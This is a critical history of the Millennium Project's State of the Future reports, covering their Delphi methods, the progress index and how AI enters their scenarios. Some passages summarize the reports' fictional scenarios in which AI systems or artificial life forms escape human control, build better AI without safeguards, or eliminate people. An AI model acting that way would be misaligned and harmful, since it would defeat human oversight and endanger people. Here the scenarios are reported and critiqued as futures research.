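# The Millennium Project's State of the Future Reports, 1997 to 2026

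## How the series began: an expert survey of the world's main problems, 1996 to 2000

*State of the Future* is a series of reports on the world's long-term prospects. The Millennium Project, a think tank in Washington, D.C., has published twenty editions since 1997. Regular subjects include climate change, water, disease, war, energy and new technology. The project works mainly by questionnaire, asking futurists (people who study possible futures professionally), scholars, planners and officials in many countries what they expect and what they think should be done. A small staff turns the answers into a book. Since 2001 the project has also computed the State of the Future Index, a single number meant to show whether the human outlook is improving.

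The first editions contained almost nothing about artificial intelligence. The latest State of the Future, from 2024, describes governing advanced AI as possibly the hardest management problem humanity has ever faced.

### Founders, publishers and editions

The Millennium Project dates its founding to 1996, after a three-year feasibility study funded by the United Nations University, UNESCO, the United Nations Development Programme and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Hundreds of people supply judgments for the reports, and two or three people write them up. Jerome Glenn, the project's director, and Theodore Gordon were the only named authors until 2007, and Elizabeth Florescu was added on the 2008 edition. Glenn and Florescu say in the acknowledgments of a later volume that Glenn wrote the executive summary, led the research on the world problems and drafted the scenarios.

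The American Council for the United Nations University published the first ten editions, and the World Federation of UN Associations published one. The project has published the reports itself since 2008.

| Editions | Publisher | Number | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 to 2006, yearly | American Council for the United Nations University | 10 | 10 |
| 2007 | World Federation of UN Associations | 1 | 11 |
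| 2008 to 2012, yearly | The Millennium Project | 5 | 16 |
| 2013-14 | The Millennium Project | 1 | 17 |
| 2015-16 | The Millennium Project | 1 | 18 |
| 19.0 (2017), later 19.1 | The Millennium Project | 1 | 19 |
| 20.0 (2024) | The Millennium Project | 1 | 20 |

The catalogue on The Millennium Project's *State of the Future* page still gives a count of 19 at the top, but the list below runs to 20. Version 19.1 is version 19.0 with thirty pages of graphics added, so they are one edition. The launch slides for The Millennium Project's *2015-16 State of the Future* list it as the 18th, as the table does.

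### The reports' three kinds of AI

The executive summary of The Millennium Project's *State of the Future* 20.0 defines three kinds of AI, using terms the early editions lacked. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) has limited purposes, such as diagnosing cancer or driving a car, and the summary includes today's generative AI in this category. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would learn and act autonomously on many new problems as well as people or better. Given an objective, it could search data, telephone people and rewrite its own code to gain an ability it lacked. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would set its own goals and act beyond human control and understanding.

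State of the Future draws an unusual line between ANI and AGI. The distinction depends more on autonomous action and self-editing than on breadth, so a program that can answer questions on nearly any subject still counts as narrow.

### How a Delphi survey works

The project's main tool is the Delphi survey, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War. The organizers first choose a panel and write a questionnaire. Each panelist answers alone, usually with ratings and a few lines of reasons. The organizers then compute the group result and send it back together with the reasons, but without names. Panelists who find the reasons persuasive may change their answers, and the organizers repeat the cycle until opinions settle or time runs out. Anonymity is there to stop a famous or forceful participant from carrying the room. (The project later moved to the Real-Time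 Delphi, an online version without rounds.)

The record of one such survey, from the project's 1999–2000 study of the next thousand years, is unusually full. *Very Long-Range Scenarios* (2012), reprinted on the disc of the 2012 edition, reports that panelists rated 19 factors from 1 to 5 on how plausible it was that each would influence human life in a thousand years, how important its effect would be, and how far policy or money could change its course. The staff multiplied the three averages for each factor. Human-environment dynamics scored highest, at about 70.1 (4.114 × 4.163 × 4.095), and communication with other species scored lowest, at 20.3.

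The averages are given to three decimals, which is more precision than the survey had. Most of them are consistent with a little over 40 answers per question (4.302, for instance, is 185 divided by 43), so the eighth and ninth factors could have swapped places if two panelists had given a plausibility rating one point higher. The ranking also comes from the first round, before panelists had seen each other's reasons. Without that step, which distinguishes a Delphi survey from a poll, the ranking is an ordinary poll of a small panel. The second round mostly collected comments on draft scenarios.

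Nodes do most of the work of finding panelists. A Node is a group of people and institutions in one country or region that identifies experts there, translates questionnaires and runs workshops. Chase-Dunn (1997) reported in *The Millennium Project*, an email to a scholars' mailing list, that the project had or was creating Nodes in a dozen cities. The project had 56 Nodes by 2015 and now counts 72.

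### From 362 developments to 15 challenges

The series began with a survey about the most important issues facing humanity. According to The Millennium Project's *15 Global Challenges History*, the project consulted an international panel of futurists, scholars and decision-makers in 1996-97 through a literature review, several Delphi rounds and interviews. It identified 182 developments and 131 actions to address them, and condensed these into 15 Global Issues. A year later it repeated the exercise for opportunities, collected 180 developments and 213 actions, and condensed those into 15 Global Opportunities. In 1998 the project's Planning Committee decided to merge the two lists into the 15 Global Challenges, with 213 actions, so that readers could follow one set of items over time.

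The project describes both repeated numbers, the 15s and the 213s, as pure coincidence. That is hard to accept for the 15s, at least as a fact about the world, because people who have just sorted one long list under 15 headings are likely to find 15 comfortable the next time. The two surveys had produced 344 actions in total. Keeping only the second year's actions would also give 213, though the project says nobody aimed at any number.

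A smaller discrepancy concerns the number of developments in the second survey. The Millennium Project's *Exploratory Scenarios* (2012), a text from 1998, gives "some 150", but the item numbers in the same chapter go up to at least 161. The figure of 180, which Glenn and Gordon (1998) gave at the time in *Issues and Opportunities for the Future*, is therefore more credible.

Disease is a good case to follow through these steps. In the scenarios chapter The Millennium Project printed the 25 developments that the 1996 panel had rated most important, on a scale where 1 is the top score. Four of them concern infection:

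- resistance to antibiotics (eighth, with 1.68);
- HIV in a quarter of adults in essentially all cities of sub-Saharan Africa (fourteenth, 1.82);
- microorganisms immune to drugs or pesticides (seventeenth, 1.84);
- new and re-emerging diseases (twenty-first, 1.92).

The corresponding 1997 list of opportunities puts new vaccines second and cheap, effective malaria drugs seventh. After the merger, the threat and its remedies came under one challenge, which The Millennium Project later abbreviated to "Communicable diseases, Immune Microorganisms". The project's history gives the totals but not which items went into which challenge, so this path is inferred from the wording, which leaves little doubt.

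The grouping was of some use because the list contained near-duplicates, which overstated how many distinct problems the panel saw. Antibiotic resistance and immune microorganisms are nearly the same item, as are two entries on the gap between rich and poor.

But the grouping also lost information. The HIV entry contains a number and a place, so anyone can compare it with what later happened, which is impossible with a heading like "Communicable diseases". The panel's priorities were lost too. In 1996 it put population growth among poor nations first and the scarcity of fresh water second, whereas The Millennium Project now insists that Challenge 1 is no more or less important than Challenge 15. Nothing in the project's history suggests that the panelists had a vote on the headings.

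The State of the World Forum, an American non-profit, commissioned a special report on the 15 challenges, which all countries received as they prepared for the UN Millennium Summit in 2000. The project claims only an indirect connection to the UN development goals that followed, because those goals drew on many sources.

### Who was on the panels, and what their agreement is worth

Glenn and Gordon say that about 250 people from around the world contributed to the 1998 report, and that policy makers and advisers judged how effective the proposed actions would be. *The world in 2050*, a 1999 journal article, drew on 550 futurists, scholars, business planners and policy advisers. These are respectable numbers for a questionnaire that takes hours to fill in, but the participants were not a sample of any defined population, so no margin of error can be calculated.

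People already in the network chose most of the rest. For the thousand-year study, the project began with people who had attended seminars of its partner, the Foundation for the Future, and added names from its Nodes, other institutes, web searches and the literature. Recruitment could also be quite loose. In 1997, Chase-Dunn passed on by email an invitation to a project survey about the lessons of history, and any subscriber could reply. Either way, the people who answer already think long-range questionnaires about humanity are worth their time.

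This limits what their agreement can show. If 250 people read the same books and meet at the same conferences, their shared opinion may be much weaker evidence than 250 opinions formed separately. Feedback between rounds can add to the problem, because a panelist with an unusual view may drift toward the average out of politeness or fatigue, and Delphi results don't show whether the panelist was persuaded. Agreement among invited futurists is good evidence of what informed and worried people thought deserved attention in 1997, but weak evidence that the things they named would happen.

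Some participants largely agreed. When the project asked global modelers for advice in 1998, one replied that models built on judgment are only "agreed upon representations of a group's consensus on how the world works". Another warned that methods that look exact create illusions of near-certainty. In a chapter on methods for exploring the future, Avin (2024) counts expert surveys among the useful group techniques but thinks workshops, scenarios and role-plays are perhaps the most promising, if they are realistic and based on data.

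The project answers such doubts by pointing to its Nodes, which it says bring in views that a panel picked in Washington would miss. The 1997 list of opportunities partly supports this. It includes South Africa's reconciliation movement, village lending on the model of Bangladesh's Grameen Bank, and the malaria drug artemisinin, all of which a purely American panel might well have missed. But the Nodes vary the panel much more by country and language than by outlook, and futurists in Helsinki and Buenos Aires may disagree less than a futurist and an economist in the same city.

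The Millennium Project also says that there is more consensus about the world situation than the news media suggest. This is surely true of the 15 headings, but agreement at that level means little, since hardly anyone denies that clean water or peace matters. The disagreements are about the actions, which somebody has to pay for.

### AI in the scenarios of 1998 to 2000

AI is absent from the 25 top issues of 1996 and the 24 opportunities printed for 1997. The closest item is the first opportunity, the convergence of information and communication technologies, including the Internet, with social technologies. The final 15 challenges include one on information technology. Its name is "Global Convergence of IT" in the website menu beside The Millennium Project's *Future Work/Technology 2050 Global Scenarios* (2018). AI appears in the challenge's name only in a list from after the start of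 the COVID pandemic.

The project also wrote scenarios, stories of how a future could come about, meant to test decisions rather than predict. For the exploratory set of 1998, the staff asked participants which forces should distinguish the imagined worlds, and about 35 people replied. Four forces with two extremes each give 16 possible worlds, and the staff wrote up four. (In the text they name leadership as one of the four forces, but their table of the 16 worlds lists threats to security instead, which had drawn more votes.) They then adjusted the inputs of International Futures, a computer model of the world's population and economy, to suit each story. In the optimistic "Cybertopia", for example, they raised investment in every region by 10 percent, and in "Passive Mean World" they cut it by 5 percent. The curves in the chapter therefore show what follows from the staff's assumptions.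 The staff acknowledged this and said they used the model for consistency, not accuracy.

Only one of the four stories mentions AI. In "Trading Places", Asia overtakes the West and China exports a biochip that turns artificial intelligence into "the real thing". Codes throughout the chapter mark passages that rest on a panel's developments, but the sentence about the biochip has none. The staff had adapted the story from one that a consultancy, The Futures Group, wrote for NASA, so the mention of AI probably came from there and not from the panel. Even "Cybertopia", where people spend most of their waking hours online, doesn't mention AI, and its "global brain" consists of human minds connected by the Internet.

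The 1999 edition had a different kind of scenario, a normative one, which describes a desirable world and how people got there. Participants rated 15 values it should realize. Environmental sustainability, plenty, global ethics and peace ranked highest, and the preservation of the human species came ninth. In The Millennium Project's *Global Normative Scenario to the Year 2050* (2012), brain-like AI systems built on neural networks help people make better decisions, software translates between languages, and people get timely medical and financial information. When the inventor Ray Kurzweil's website reprinted the text as *2050 Global Normative Scenarios* (Glenn and Gordon, 2002), Kurzweil objected that such changes would arrive much earlier than 2050. Kurzweil was right about translation and medical answers, but the scenario also has a quarter of a million people working in space by 2050,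 which still looks far off.

AI first appeared as a danger in the thousand-year study, although the questionnaire did not list it separately. It was part of "Conscious-Technology", a merging of people with AI, nanotechnology, genetic engineering and other fields, which ranked ninth of the 19 factors. Control over the forces able to destroy humanity ranked eighth. The panel gave it one of the highest scores for importance but a fairly low one for plausibility.

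For the 2000 edition, Glenn and Gordon wrote *Millennium 3000 Scenarios*, six stories based on the panel's comments that went further than the ratings. In one, written mainly by Glenn, the survivors of wars and earthquakes build artificial life forms to run their energy, food and water. By the twenty-fourth century humanity is gone, and the artificial life forms may have killed the last people because they saw them as a threat. In another of Glenn's stories, artificial life forms grow too various for any human to understand or control. Gordon wrote about a robot empire. In 2235 a wireless network joins the world's machines, allowing them to share everything they learn, and humans become a race that the machines tolerate and pity. People regain control only through a secret campaign over three generations to end the robots' ability to copy themselves.

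One question raised during the review of these drafts was whether AI would free people to develop their minds or "enslave or eliminate us". By 2000, Glenn and Gordon had thus published the idea of machines beyond human control, but they placed it a century or more away. In the 2024 edition they write that AGI could arrive within the decade.

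## The annual reports of 2001 to 2012: an index of progress, with AI as one technology among many

The annual reports from 2001 to 2012 dealt mostly with the 15 challenges, and their main new feature was the State of the Future Index. In 2003 the project moved a milder version of the robot stories to 2025, and in 2007 it asked a panel how likely computers were to be smarter than people by 2030, but neither took up much space.

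### A short book and a very long disc

The reports came as a thin paperback with a CD. The 2006 edition had 125 printed pages and 5,400 on the disc, according to KurzweilAI's *The Millennium Project’s 2006 State of the Future published* (2006). The contents page of The Millennium Project's *2007 State of the Future* (2007) lists about 6,000 pages on that year's disc. The 2007 paperback has 32 pages on the 15 challenges, about two pages each, then 10 on the index, 26 on the future of education and 14 on environmental security.

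The disc grew because each edition held the year's studies in full along with the project's earlier work back to 1996. If the project removed nothing between editions, about nine-tenths of the 2007 disc came from earlier years.

The format suited busy officials, but it separated the claims from the evidence. The Millennium Project says that the book carried a short overview of each challenge, with regional notes, while the more detailed and better documented text was on the disc. A reader who doubted a sentence in the book had to search thousands of pages for its basis. (From 2012 the project moved this material to a website, the Global Futures Intelligence System.)

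William Halal, president of the forecasting company TechCast Global, called the series "Strategic planning for the planet; must reading for world leaders" in an endorsement at the front of *State of the Future 19.1* (Glenn and Florescu, 2017). Two pages later, the book lists him among the reviewers of the first drafts of its chapters on the challenges. The book discloses this overlap, which is common in a small field, but Halal's praise is that of a contributor and carries less weight than an outsider's would.

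### How the State of the Future Index works

Gordon developed the index in 2000-01. A Delphi panel chose the indicators that would best show progress or regress on each challenge, and gave the best and worst values each might have in ten years. The index combines 20 years of past data with a ten-year outlook.

Glenn and Florescu print a chart for each of the 29 indicators in the 2017 version, with the best and worst values marked. They include income per person, infant mortality, forest area, the number of wars and the share of parliamentary seats held by women. These come in dollars, percentages and plain counts, so the calculation has to bring them to a common scale. In its simplest form, an index with these ingredients takes two steps:

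scaled value = (value − worst) ÷ (best − worst)

index = weighted sum of scaled values in the chosen year ÷ weighted sum in the base year

Each indicator scores 0 at its worst value and 1 at its best, even when a lower number is better, as with infant deaths. The weights reflect how much each indicator matters and add up to 1. Dividing the index by its base-year value sets that year at 1.0, so 1.1 means that the outlook has improved by ten percent, though it is unclear exactly what a ten percent improvement means. The published charts use this kind of scale, and the axis for a national index for Pakistan, for example, runs from 0.4 to 1.4.

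Suppose there are only two indicators. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Indicator | Worst | Best | Now | In ten years | Scaled now | Scaled in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People online (%) | 40 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Wars under way | 60 | 10 | 30 | 45 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

With equal weights, the sum is 0.40 now (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) and 0.55 in ten years (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3). The index rises from 1.0 to 1.375, so the world seems to be doing very well.

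If wars instead have a weight of 0.8 and Internet access 0.2, the sum falls from 0.52 to 0.40 and the index from 1.0 to about 0.77. The only difference from the previous calculation is the judgment of how bad wars are compared with lacking Internet access. The index rises if Internet access has more than a third of the weight and falls if it has less.

The best and worst values matter just as much, although they look more technical. If the panel sets the worst case at 110 wars instead of 60, the scaled value for wars drops only from 0.80 to 0.65. With the same weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the sum is 0.68 in both years, so the index doesn't move. A panelist who imagines a terrible worst case therefore makes an increase in wars count for less, presumably the opposite of what they intended.

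The project later added Trend Impact Analysis, a forecasting method that accounts for events that would break a trend. An analyst first extends the curve of past data. Experts then list possible events and estimate how likely each one is, how far it would move the indicator and how long that would take. A computer simulates the ten years many times, with each event happening or not according to its probability, and calculates the typical result and the spread of results.

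In the invented example, a peace agreement might have a 40 percent chance of happening within the decade, and it would end ten wars if it did. The average over many runs is then 41 wars (45 − 0.4 × 10) instead of 45, and with equal weights the average index after ten years is 1.475 instead of 1.375. The 40 percent is a guess, but readers can see it and argue with it, whereas an analyst who only extends the curve is treating the agreement as impossible.

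### Problems with a single number

Any index of this kind lets a gain in one place pay for a loss in another. In the example, more people online make up for 15 more wars, a trade that hardly anyone would accept if asked directly. The list of 29 indicators adds some problems of its own:

- Foreign investment and health spending are in current dollars, so inflation alone can make them look better.
- Fresh water and biological capacity are both measured per person, and population growth is an indicator too. The same change therefore enters the index three times.
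- The number of wars comes from a list on Wikipedia, and in a plain count a border conflict weighs as much as a world war.
- Organized crime is one of the 15 challenges but has no indicator. Corruption is the nearest.

AI has no indicator either. The closest are Internet use, research spending and the share of highly skilled jobs. This gap is hard to avoid because indicators need 20 years of data, which new technologies don't have, so the index is weakest in the areas that are changing fastest.

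Glenn and Florescu answer part of this. They print all 29 charts separately, so a reader who distrusts the total can ignore it, and they warn that the ten-year values come from curve-fitting software and "cannot be considered projections or professional forecasts". The warning is fair, but the rest of the book doesn't follow it. The source line under every chart credits the project with a "forecast", and the executive summary cites the index as showing that the world should continue to improve over the next ten years. The same sentence adds that the environment, armed conflict, terrorism and organized crime are getting worse, which is more informative than the index.

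The message had been similar in 2012, when the index had 28 variables. That year's executive summary, which a blog reposted as *The world is improving better than most pessimists* (2012), describes a race between better ways to improve human life and problems that are growing in scale and complexity. It reports most of the data moving "slowly but surely in a positive direction". As in the example, whether humanity is winning depends on the weights.

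Ten-year outlooks from the early editions are now old enough to test, but testing them is difficult because the index is not quite the same measure from one edition to the next. The project asks a panel about the indicators and their values before each calculation. Comparing the 2007 edition's outlook for 2017 with the index published in 2017 would therefore mix changes in the world with changes in how the index is calculated. A fair test would apply the indicators, limits and weights of 2007 to the data of 2017.

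The 2017 version's ten-year projections have already failed in one clear case. Global life expectancy fell in 2020 and 2021 because of COVID, and a smooth extension of the earlier rise could not have included that fall. Trend Impact Analysis is meant to account for events such as pandemics.

### Four stories about 2025

AI was more prominent in the scenarios than in the index. The Millennium Project's *Science and Technology 2025 Global Scenarios* (2012) reprints four scenarios from 2003, which the project based on three years of studies on managing science and technology.

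In the first, "S&T Develops a Mind of Its Own", people wear CyberNow glasses and clothing, which keep them permanently online. Employers, insurers and governments give many of these away. About 10 percent of the world has the system in 2015. By 2025 nearly 70 percent is connected, 44 percent wears the equipment at least once a week, and more than half of humanity spends most of its waking hours in cyberspace. Cheap genetic medicine and brain supplements make people cleverer, so research speeds up and makes them cleverer still.

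Regulation falls behind because technology outgrows a government's rules before they take effect, and because research that one country bans moves to another. The network makes it easy to keep shifting work around the world. Some governments, afraid that others will get ahead of them, try and fail to agree on international rules to slow everything down.

An International Science and Technology Organization (ISTO) eventually fills the gap. It starts as a database of the world's research with a small staff, but governments rely on it so heavily that it begins to set priorities and rules by default. Warning software built into many kinds of products prevents several disasters and prompts governments to do their duty. The narrator wonders "who was really in charge—humans or technology?"

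This is subtler than the robot empire in the stories of 2000, and probably more useful for thinking about policy. People give up decisions a few at a time because the software is good at them, not because machines revolt, and no one ever has an obvious reason to stop. Personal software agents become so entangled with other systems that it is no longer clear who is giving the instructions. Yet AI in the full sense does not exist in this 2025. A few brain scientists claim their work could make "real artificial intelligence" possible, and the worry that machines will outstrip even people with computer aids grows only near the end.

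Comparing this scenario with the real 2025 shows which assumptions held, though it would be unfair to grade it as a forecast. The population was about 8.2 billion, compared with the scenario's 7.8 billion. More than two-thirds of people were online, as in the scenario, but they used phones instead of glasses. Speech recognition was widespread.

The story was far too optimistic about physical technology. It describes space elevators, five solar power satellites in orbit, an end to inherited disease, and 56 percent of cars running on electricity, hydrogen or natural gas. Actual AI software was in some ways ahead of the story. Companies developed it by training large models on text in data centers, not by reverse-engineering the brain or connecting everyone's clothing, as the story had imagined. The story's point about slow regulation held up well. European lawmakers, for example, had to rewrite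 parts of their AI Act after ChatGPT appeared.

The other three stories are about different dangers:

- In "The World Wakes Up", one man kills 25 million people with an engineered virus in 2021, and governments then let ISTO and the UN Security Council shut down dangerous research.
- "Please Turn Off the Spigot" is the memoir of a Brazilian scientist who helps to create a world commission for licensing risky research and later exposes it as corrupt.
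- In "Backlash", scientists defeat a plan for global control in 2015, a small country then uses a new disease as a weapon, and the commission that the world finally sets up stifles research and the economy.

The four differ most in how the world controls science, and none of the arrangements works very well. AI is a possible threat only in the first. In the other three, engineered disease causes most of the deaths, and AI either hardly matters or helps keep order. In the memoir, the reformed commission uses an "incorruptible" AI program to catch members who favor their friends, but the narrator doesn't ask who programmed it.

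### The Real-Time Delphi and the education survey of 2007

By 2006 the project was using the Real-Time Delphi, an online questionnaire that shows each participant the group's current average and the reasons others have given. When a participant enters an estimate, with or without reasons, the software immediately recalculates the average. Participants can return to read new comments and change their answers until the survey closes.

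The online survey mainly saves time, since nobody has to wait for the slowest panelist to finish a round. But in a survey with rounds, everyone gets the same summary of the first round. Online, the first person to answer sees almost no other answers and the last sees nearly the final result, so a few early answers may pull later ones toward them.

The method also depends on people coming back. In The Millennium Project's *Education and Learning Possibilities by the Year 2030*, a study that was input for a South Korean education plan, 274 people signed in and 213 answered at least one question. Of those 213, 48 percent visited more than once. The rest never saw what others wrote after they left, so they never reconsidered their answers in light of it. The number of answers per question ranged from about 100 to about 181.

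The panel estimated how likely each of 19 possibilities was to happen by 2030. Number 18 was "Smarter than human computers". A blog post, *AI* (2012), reproduces the wording, which requires machines that are "clearly smarter than humans in any way that 'smartness' can be measured". This condition is very demanding, since a machine that beats everyone at mathematics but is bad at judging people's moods would not meet it.

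The panel seems to have put the likelihood of smarter computers between 40 and 70 percent. Of the 19 possibilities, the Millennium Project lists six that the panel rated above 70 percent, including lifelong learning systems and brain-enhancing drugs, and two that it rated below 40 percent, genetically increased intelligence and microbes that improve the brain. Smarter computers are on neither list, so they are among the 11 in between. Since the panel rated 14 of the 19 above 50 percent, eight of those 11 must have been above 50 percent and three at or below it.

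Agreement was lowest in this middle range, so an average of, say, 55 percent could come from one group that was nearly certain and another that thought the idea absurd. The panelists, whom the project's Nodes had picked for a study of education, were not AI specialists.

Even 40 percent is a surprisingly high figure for 2007. If the panelists meant it, they thought there was a substantial chance that machines would do all measurable thinking better than people within 23 years. That would seem to matter more than anything else on the list, since it is hard to say what schools would then be for. The questionnaire mentioned only that roles and methods in education would be under review everywhere, and it placed the item between the items on artificial teachers and microbes.

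The panel's comments were just as calm. One concern was that portable AI devices would start a race to build "anti-artificial intelligence devices" for self-protection, and another was whether intelligent machines would reason differently from people. The project's overview of the study contains long warnings about unequal access to the new tools, but it does not address whether people could control machines smarter than themselves.

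## The reports of 2013 to 2017: AI as a threat to jobs and to human control

By the 2015-16 edition, the executive summary covered the possibility of AI outgrowing human control. But the project was more worried about jobs, and began a long study of work and technology up to 2050. Near its end, the study produced a proposal for an international system to set and enforce AI standards.

### From disc to website

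From 2012, the project kept its work on the 15 challenges in the Global Futures Intelligence System (GFIS), a subscription website. Glenn and Florescu list 13 sections for each challenge, including news, data sets, computer models, users' comments and a chart comparing the current situation with the desired one. The report on each challenge was equivalent to 100 to 300 pages. Thirty interns did research for the site and the 2017 book, and about 40 reviewers read the first drafts of the book's chapters on the challenges.

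For each new edition, the staff cut this material down to a few pages per challenge. They first did this for the 2013-14 edition, then for those of 2015-16 and 2017.

Unlike a disc, the website could be updated between editions, but the books now depended on software that somebody had to maintain. The 2017 acknowledgments thank one person for troubleshooting it. Software faults later brought the site down, and the project lost it, whereas a CD from 2007 still works in any computer with a drive. The 2017 book refers readers to the site for regional details, many of its references and the equations behind that year's index, none of which they can now check there.

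Version 19.0 came out in 2017 with 195 pages, according to The Millennium Project's launch announcement. Version 19.1 added only infographics, drawn by two members of the Bolivian Node, so what follows about 19.1 is also true of 19.0.

### The warnings of 2015-16

In the 2015-16 executive summary, The Millennium Project cites warnings by Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates that AI might grow beyond human control, but takes no position on whether they were right. It says AI and other technologies will certainly change what people think is possible, and adds that these technologies could cause massive unemployment.

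The project argues that future AI could threaten jobs by rewriting its own software. It could use feedback from networks of sensors to write, edit and install programs all over the world at once. Earlier machines replaced workers one factory at a time, which gave people some years to move to other jobs, but an improved program could reach every workplace on the same day. The project accepts that new technology may again create more jobs than it destroys, but it calls long-term unemployment "a very plausible future". It wants governments to consider a guaranteed income right away, because introducing one could take a generation or two.

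Its advice on control is much less detailed. It says people should design "human-friendly control systems" and find wise ways to merge with future technology, so that AI, quantum computing and sensor networks don't grow beyond human control. The summary doesn't explain what these control systems would do or who would build them.

Near the end, the project suggests that if leaders fail to make decisions on the scale the world's problems require, advances in AI may be needed to make up for it, much as the autonomic nervous system runs the body without conscious thought. It adds that people must first deal with the warnings of Hawking, Musk and Gates. The comparison is poor because nobody disagrees about whether the heart should beat, but people want different things from climate policy and taxation. A system that settled those questions automatically would be governing. The project's 2003 stories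 had shown how this could happen, with governments relying on a helpful network until no one was sure who was in charge.

### General AI in the 2017 edition

The warning moved to the first page of the 2017 executive summary. Glenn and Florescu write there that AI will speed up quantum computing, which will speed up AI in turn, and that this "could grow beyond human control and understanding". They no longer ask for control systems and report only that scientists, institutes and foundations are exploring how to manage the issue.

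AI does now help to develop better AI, but it runs on ordinary chips, and quantum computers have contributed almost nothing to its progress.

The chapter on Challenge 6, information technology, has an early version of the distinction between narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence. It defines narrow AI as "single-purpose", which is stricter than the 2024 edition's "limited purposes" and would exclude today's chatbots. The Millennium Project wrote in 2017 that general AI might not be possible, though some people expected it by 2030, and associated superintelligence with science fiction. It also asked how testing and certification could keep up once humans no longer fully understood how an AI system worked.

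Some of their evidence was weak and made the AI of 2017 look more advanced than it was. They report, as many news stories did at the time, that Facebook closed down chatbots that had invented a language humans could not understand. The researchers had wanted bots that negotiated in English, and they changed the experiment when the bots drifted into a kind of shorthand. The chapter on Challenge 14, science and technology, credits IBM's Watson with diagnosing cancer better than doctors, which it never reliably did.

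The chapter on Challenge 14 also warns that general AI could evolve beyond human control, and the two chapters offer two relevant actions:

- explore the elements of a global agreement on the development and use of machine learning;
- support research to prevent a future superintelligence from evolving against human interests.

The second is in the same list as removing space debris and prosecuting people who abuse patents.

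The executive summary, these two chapters and the conclusions contain no more than a page in total about general AI or loss of control. The conclusions mention AI once, in a list with terrorism, climate change and financial ethics. Chapter 4, on the future of work, has far more. It takes up 52 of the 207 pages before the appendices, and most of the chapter is fiction.

### What the first panel expected for jobs

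That chapter came from the Work/Technology 2050 study. The study began with a review of earlier research, then ran a Real-Time Delphi, the online survey without rounds. Daheim and Wintermann report in *2050*, an analysis for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, that 298 experts took part. The Nodes had chosen them. Seventy percent came from Europe or North America, and men outnumbered women four to one.

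The first question was how much of the world could be unemployed if political and economic systems stayed the same and technology kept accelerating. Unemployment was then about 6 percent. The average answers were:

| Year | Expected unemployment |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 11% |
| 2030 | 16% |
| 2040 | 20% |
| 2050 | 24% |

Individual answers varied widely, and some panelists expected 50 percent or even almost total unemployment by 2050. They considered robotics the strongest cause, ahead of both AI and combinations of technologies. One panelist doubted that self-learning AI would arrive by 2050 but thought it "would change everything" if it did.

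So far the estimates have been much too high. According to the International Labour Organization, global unemployment stayed below 7 percent in 2020, despite the pandemic, and was about 5 percent in 2025, with little change expected for 2026. The rate would have to more than triple by 2030 to reach the panel's figure, though particular occupations can lose jobs even when global unemployment is low.

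Daheim and Wintermann point out that panelists who knew more about AI and forecasting gave higher estimates. For 2020, those with more technical expertise expected 14 percent instead of 11, which was less accurate than the estimate of the panel as a whole. They may have judged correctly what machines would be able to do but overestimated how quickly employers would use them. In any case, this is a reason not to give the experts' figures for 2050 extra weight.

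Fifty-nine percent of the panel thought that some form of guaranteed income would be absolutely necessary or very important by 2050. In their comments, some panelists saw it as one of the few ways to make mass unemployment bearable, while others thought it would slow growth and deepen poverty.

The project later exaggerated the result on jobs. The Millennium Project's *Work/Technology 2050* (2019), a draft of the study's final report, states in its summary that "a growing body" of AI experts believes half the world could be unemployed by 2050. The summary names none of these experts, and half is about twice the average estimate of the study's own panel.

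### Three scenarios for 2050

Glenn used the survey to write three scenarios and then revised them after three more Real-Time Delphi surveys. More than 450 people took part in the four surveys. Each story has a world workforce of 6 billion, divided as follows (in billions):

| Scenario | Employed | Self-employed | Informal economy | Unemployed or in transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's Complicated | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
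| Political/Economic Turmoil | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| If Humans Were Free | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The panel's average of 24 percent falls between 1 billion out of 6 (about 17 percent) and 2 billion out of 6 (about 33 percent). In the third story, the remaining billion are moving into self-employment.

"It's Complicated" describes a muddled future in which synthetic biology creates many jobs and basic incomes become affordable in the mid-2030s, after technology has made living cheaper. General AI is supposed to pursue goals that humans set, but by 2040 some computer-game characters with advanced AI have developed their own goals and caused a few disasters, and volunteer hackers stop them.

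In "Political/Economic Turmoil", governments ignore the problem until it is too late. So many developers are working so quickly that few install safeguards, and AI systems start to build better AI systems without human control. A United Cyber Command of governments, companies and universities fails to contain them. When strange things happen that nobody can explain, people start to believe in good and bad superintelligences, as their ancestors believed in weather gods.

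"If Humans Were Free" is the most useful on controlling AI. In its story, the public comes to believe in the mid-2020s that general AI is on its way and fears that superintelligence will follow too quickly for anyone to prepare. One movement wants to stop all research on general AI, and another wants to prove that developers can build it with ethics. The first movement fails, but its pressure forces companies to cooperate on safety, and the superintelligence that follows works with humanity. People depend on it without fully understanding it, which the narrator compares to depending on gravity.

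The comparison is too comforting, because gravity has no goals and doesn't change its behavior when people try to control it. The story also never explains the hardest part, which is what the companies did to make their AI safe. It mentions "initial conditions" and constant feedback from humans, but otherwise relies on good luck.

General AI appears in the 2030s in all three stories. None covers a world in which it arrives in the 2020s or never arrives, although some of the first panel doubted that it would arrive by 2050. The stories are therefore more useful for comparing responses to general AI than for judging how urgently a response is needed.

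Glenn and his colleagues wrote the scenarios to prompt ideas, but The Millennium Project's announcement of version 19.0 lists among its "insights" that about 3 billion people could live in a "Self-Actualization Economy" by 2050. That is the number of self-employed people in the third scenario, an optimistic one. The staff assumed the figure, and no survey or model supports it as a forecast.

### From jobs to governing AI

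The Nodes then used the scenarios in about 30 workshops in some 20 countries. Participants discussed education, government, business and labor, science, and culture, and suggested actions. Glenn and Florescu printed an initial list of about 100 suggestions in 2017, after 24 of the workshops. Many concerned self-employment, retraining and basic income. One was to work out the likely effects of narrow and general AI year by year, but the list did not include international standards for AI.

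The project had such a proposal by September 2018, when it had reduced more than 250 suggestions to 93 actions and was asking five panels to rate them. One of the 22 actions for governments was to create international standards for narrow and general AI, with a system to enforce them, perhaps similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The 2017 book had already suggested a global agreement on machine learning in one chapter and a body like the IAEA in another, though that body was meant to deter cyber and information warfare.

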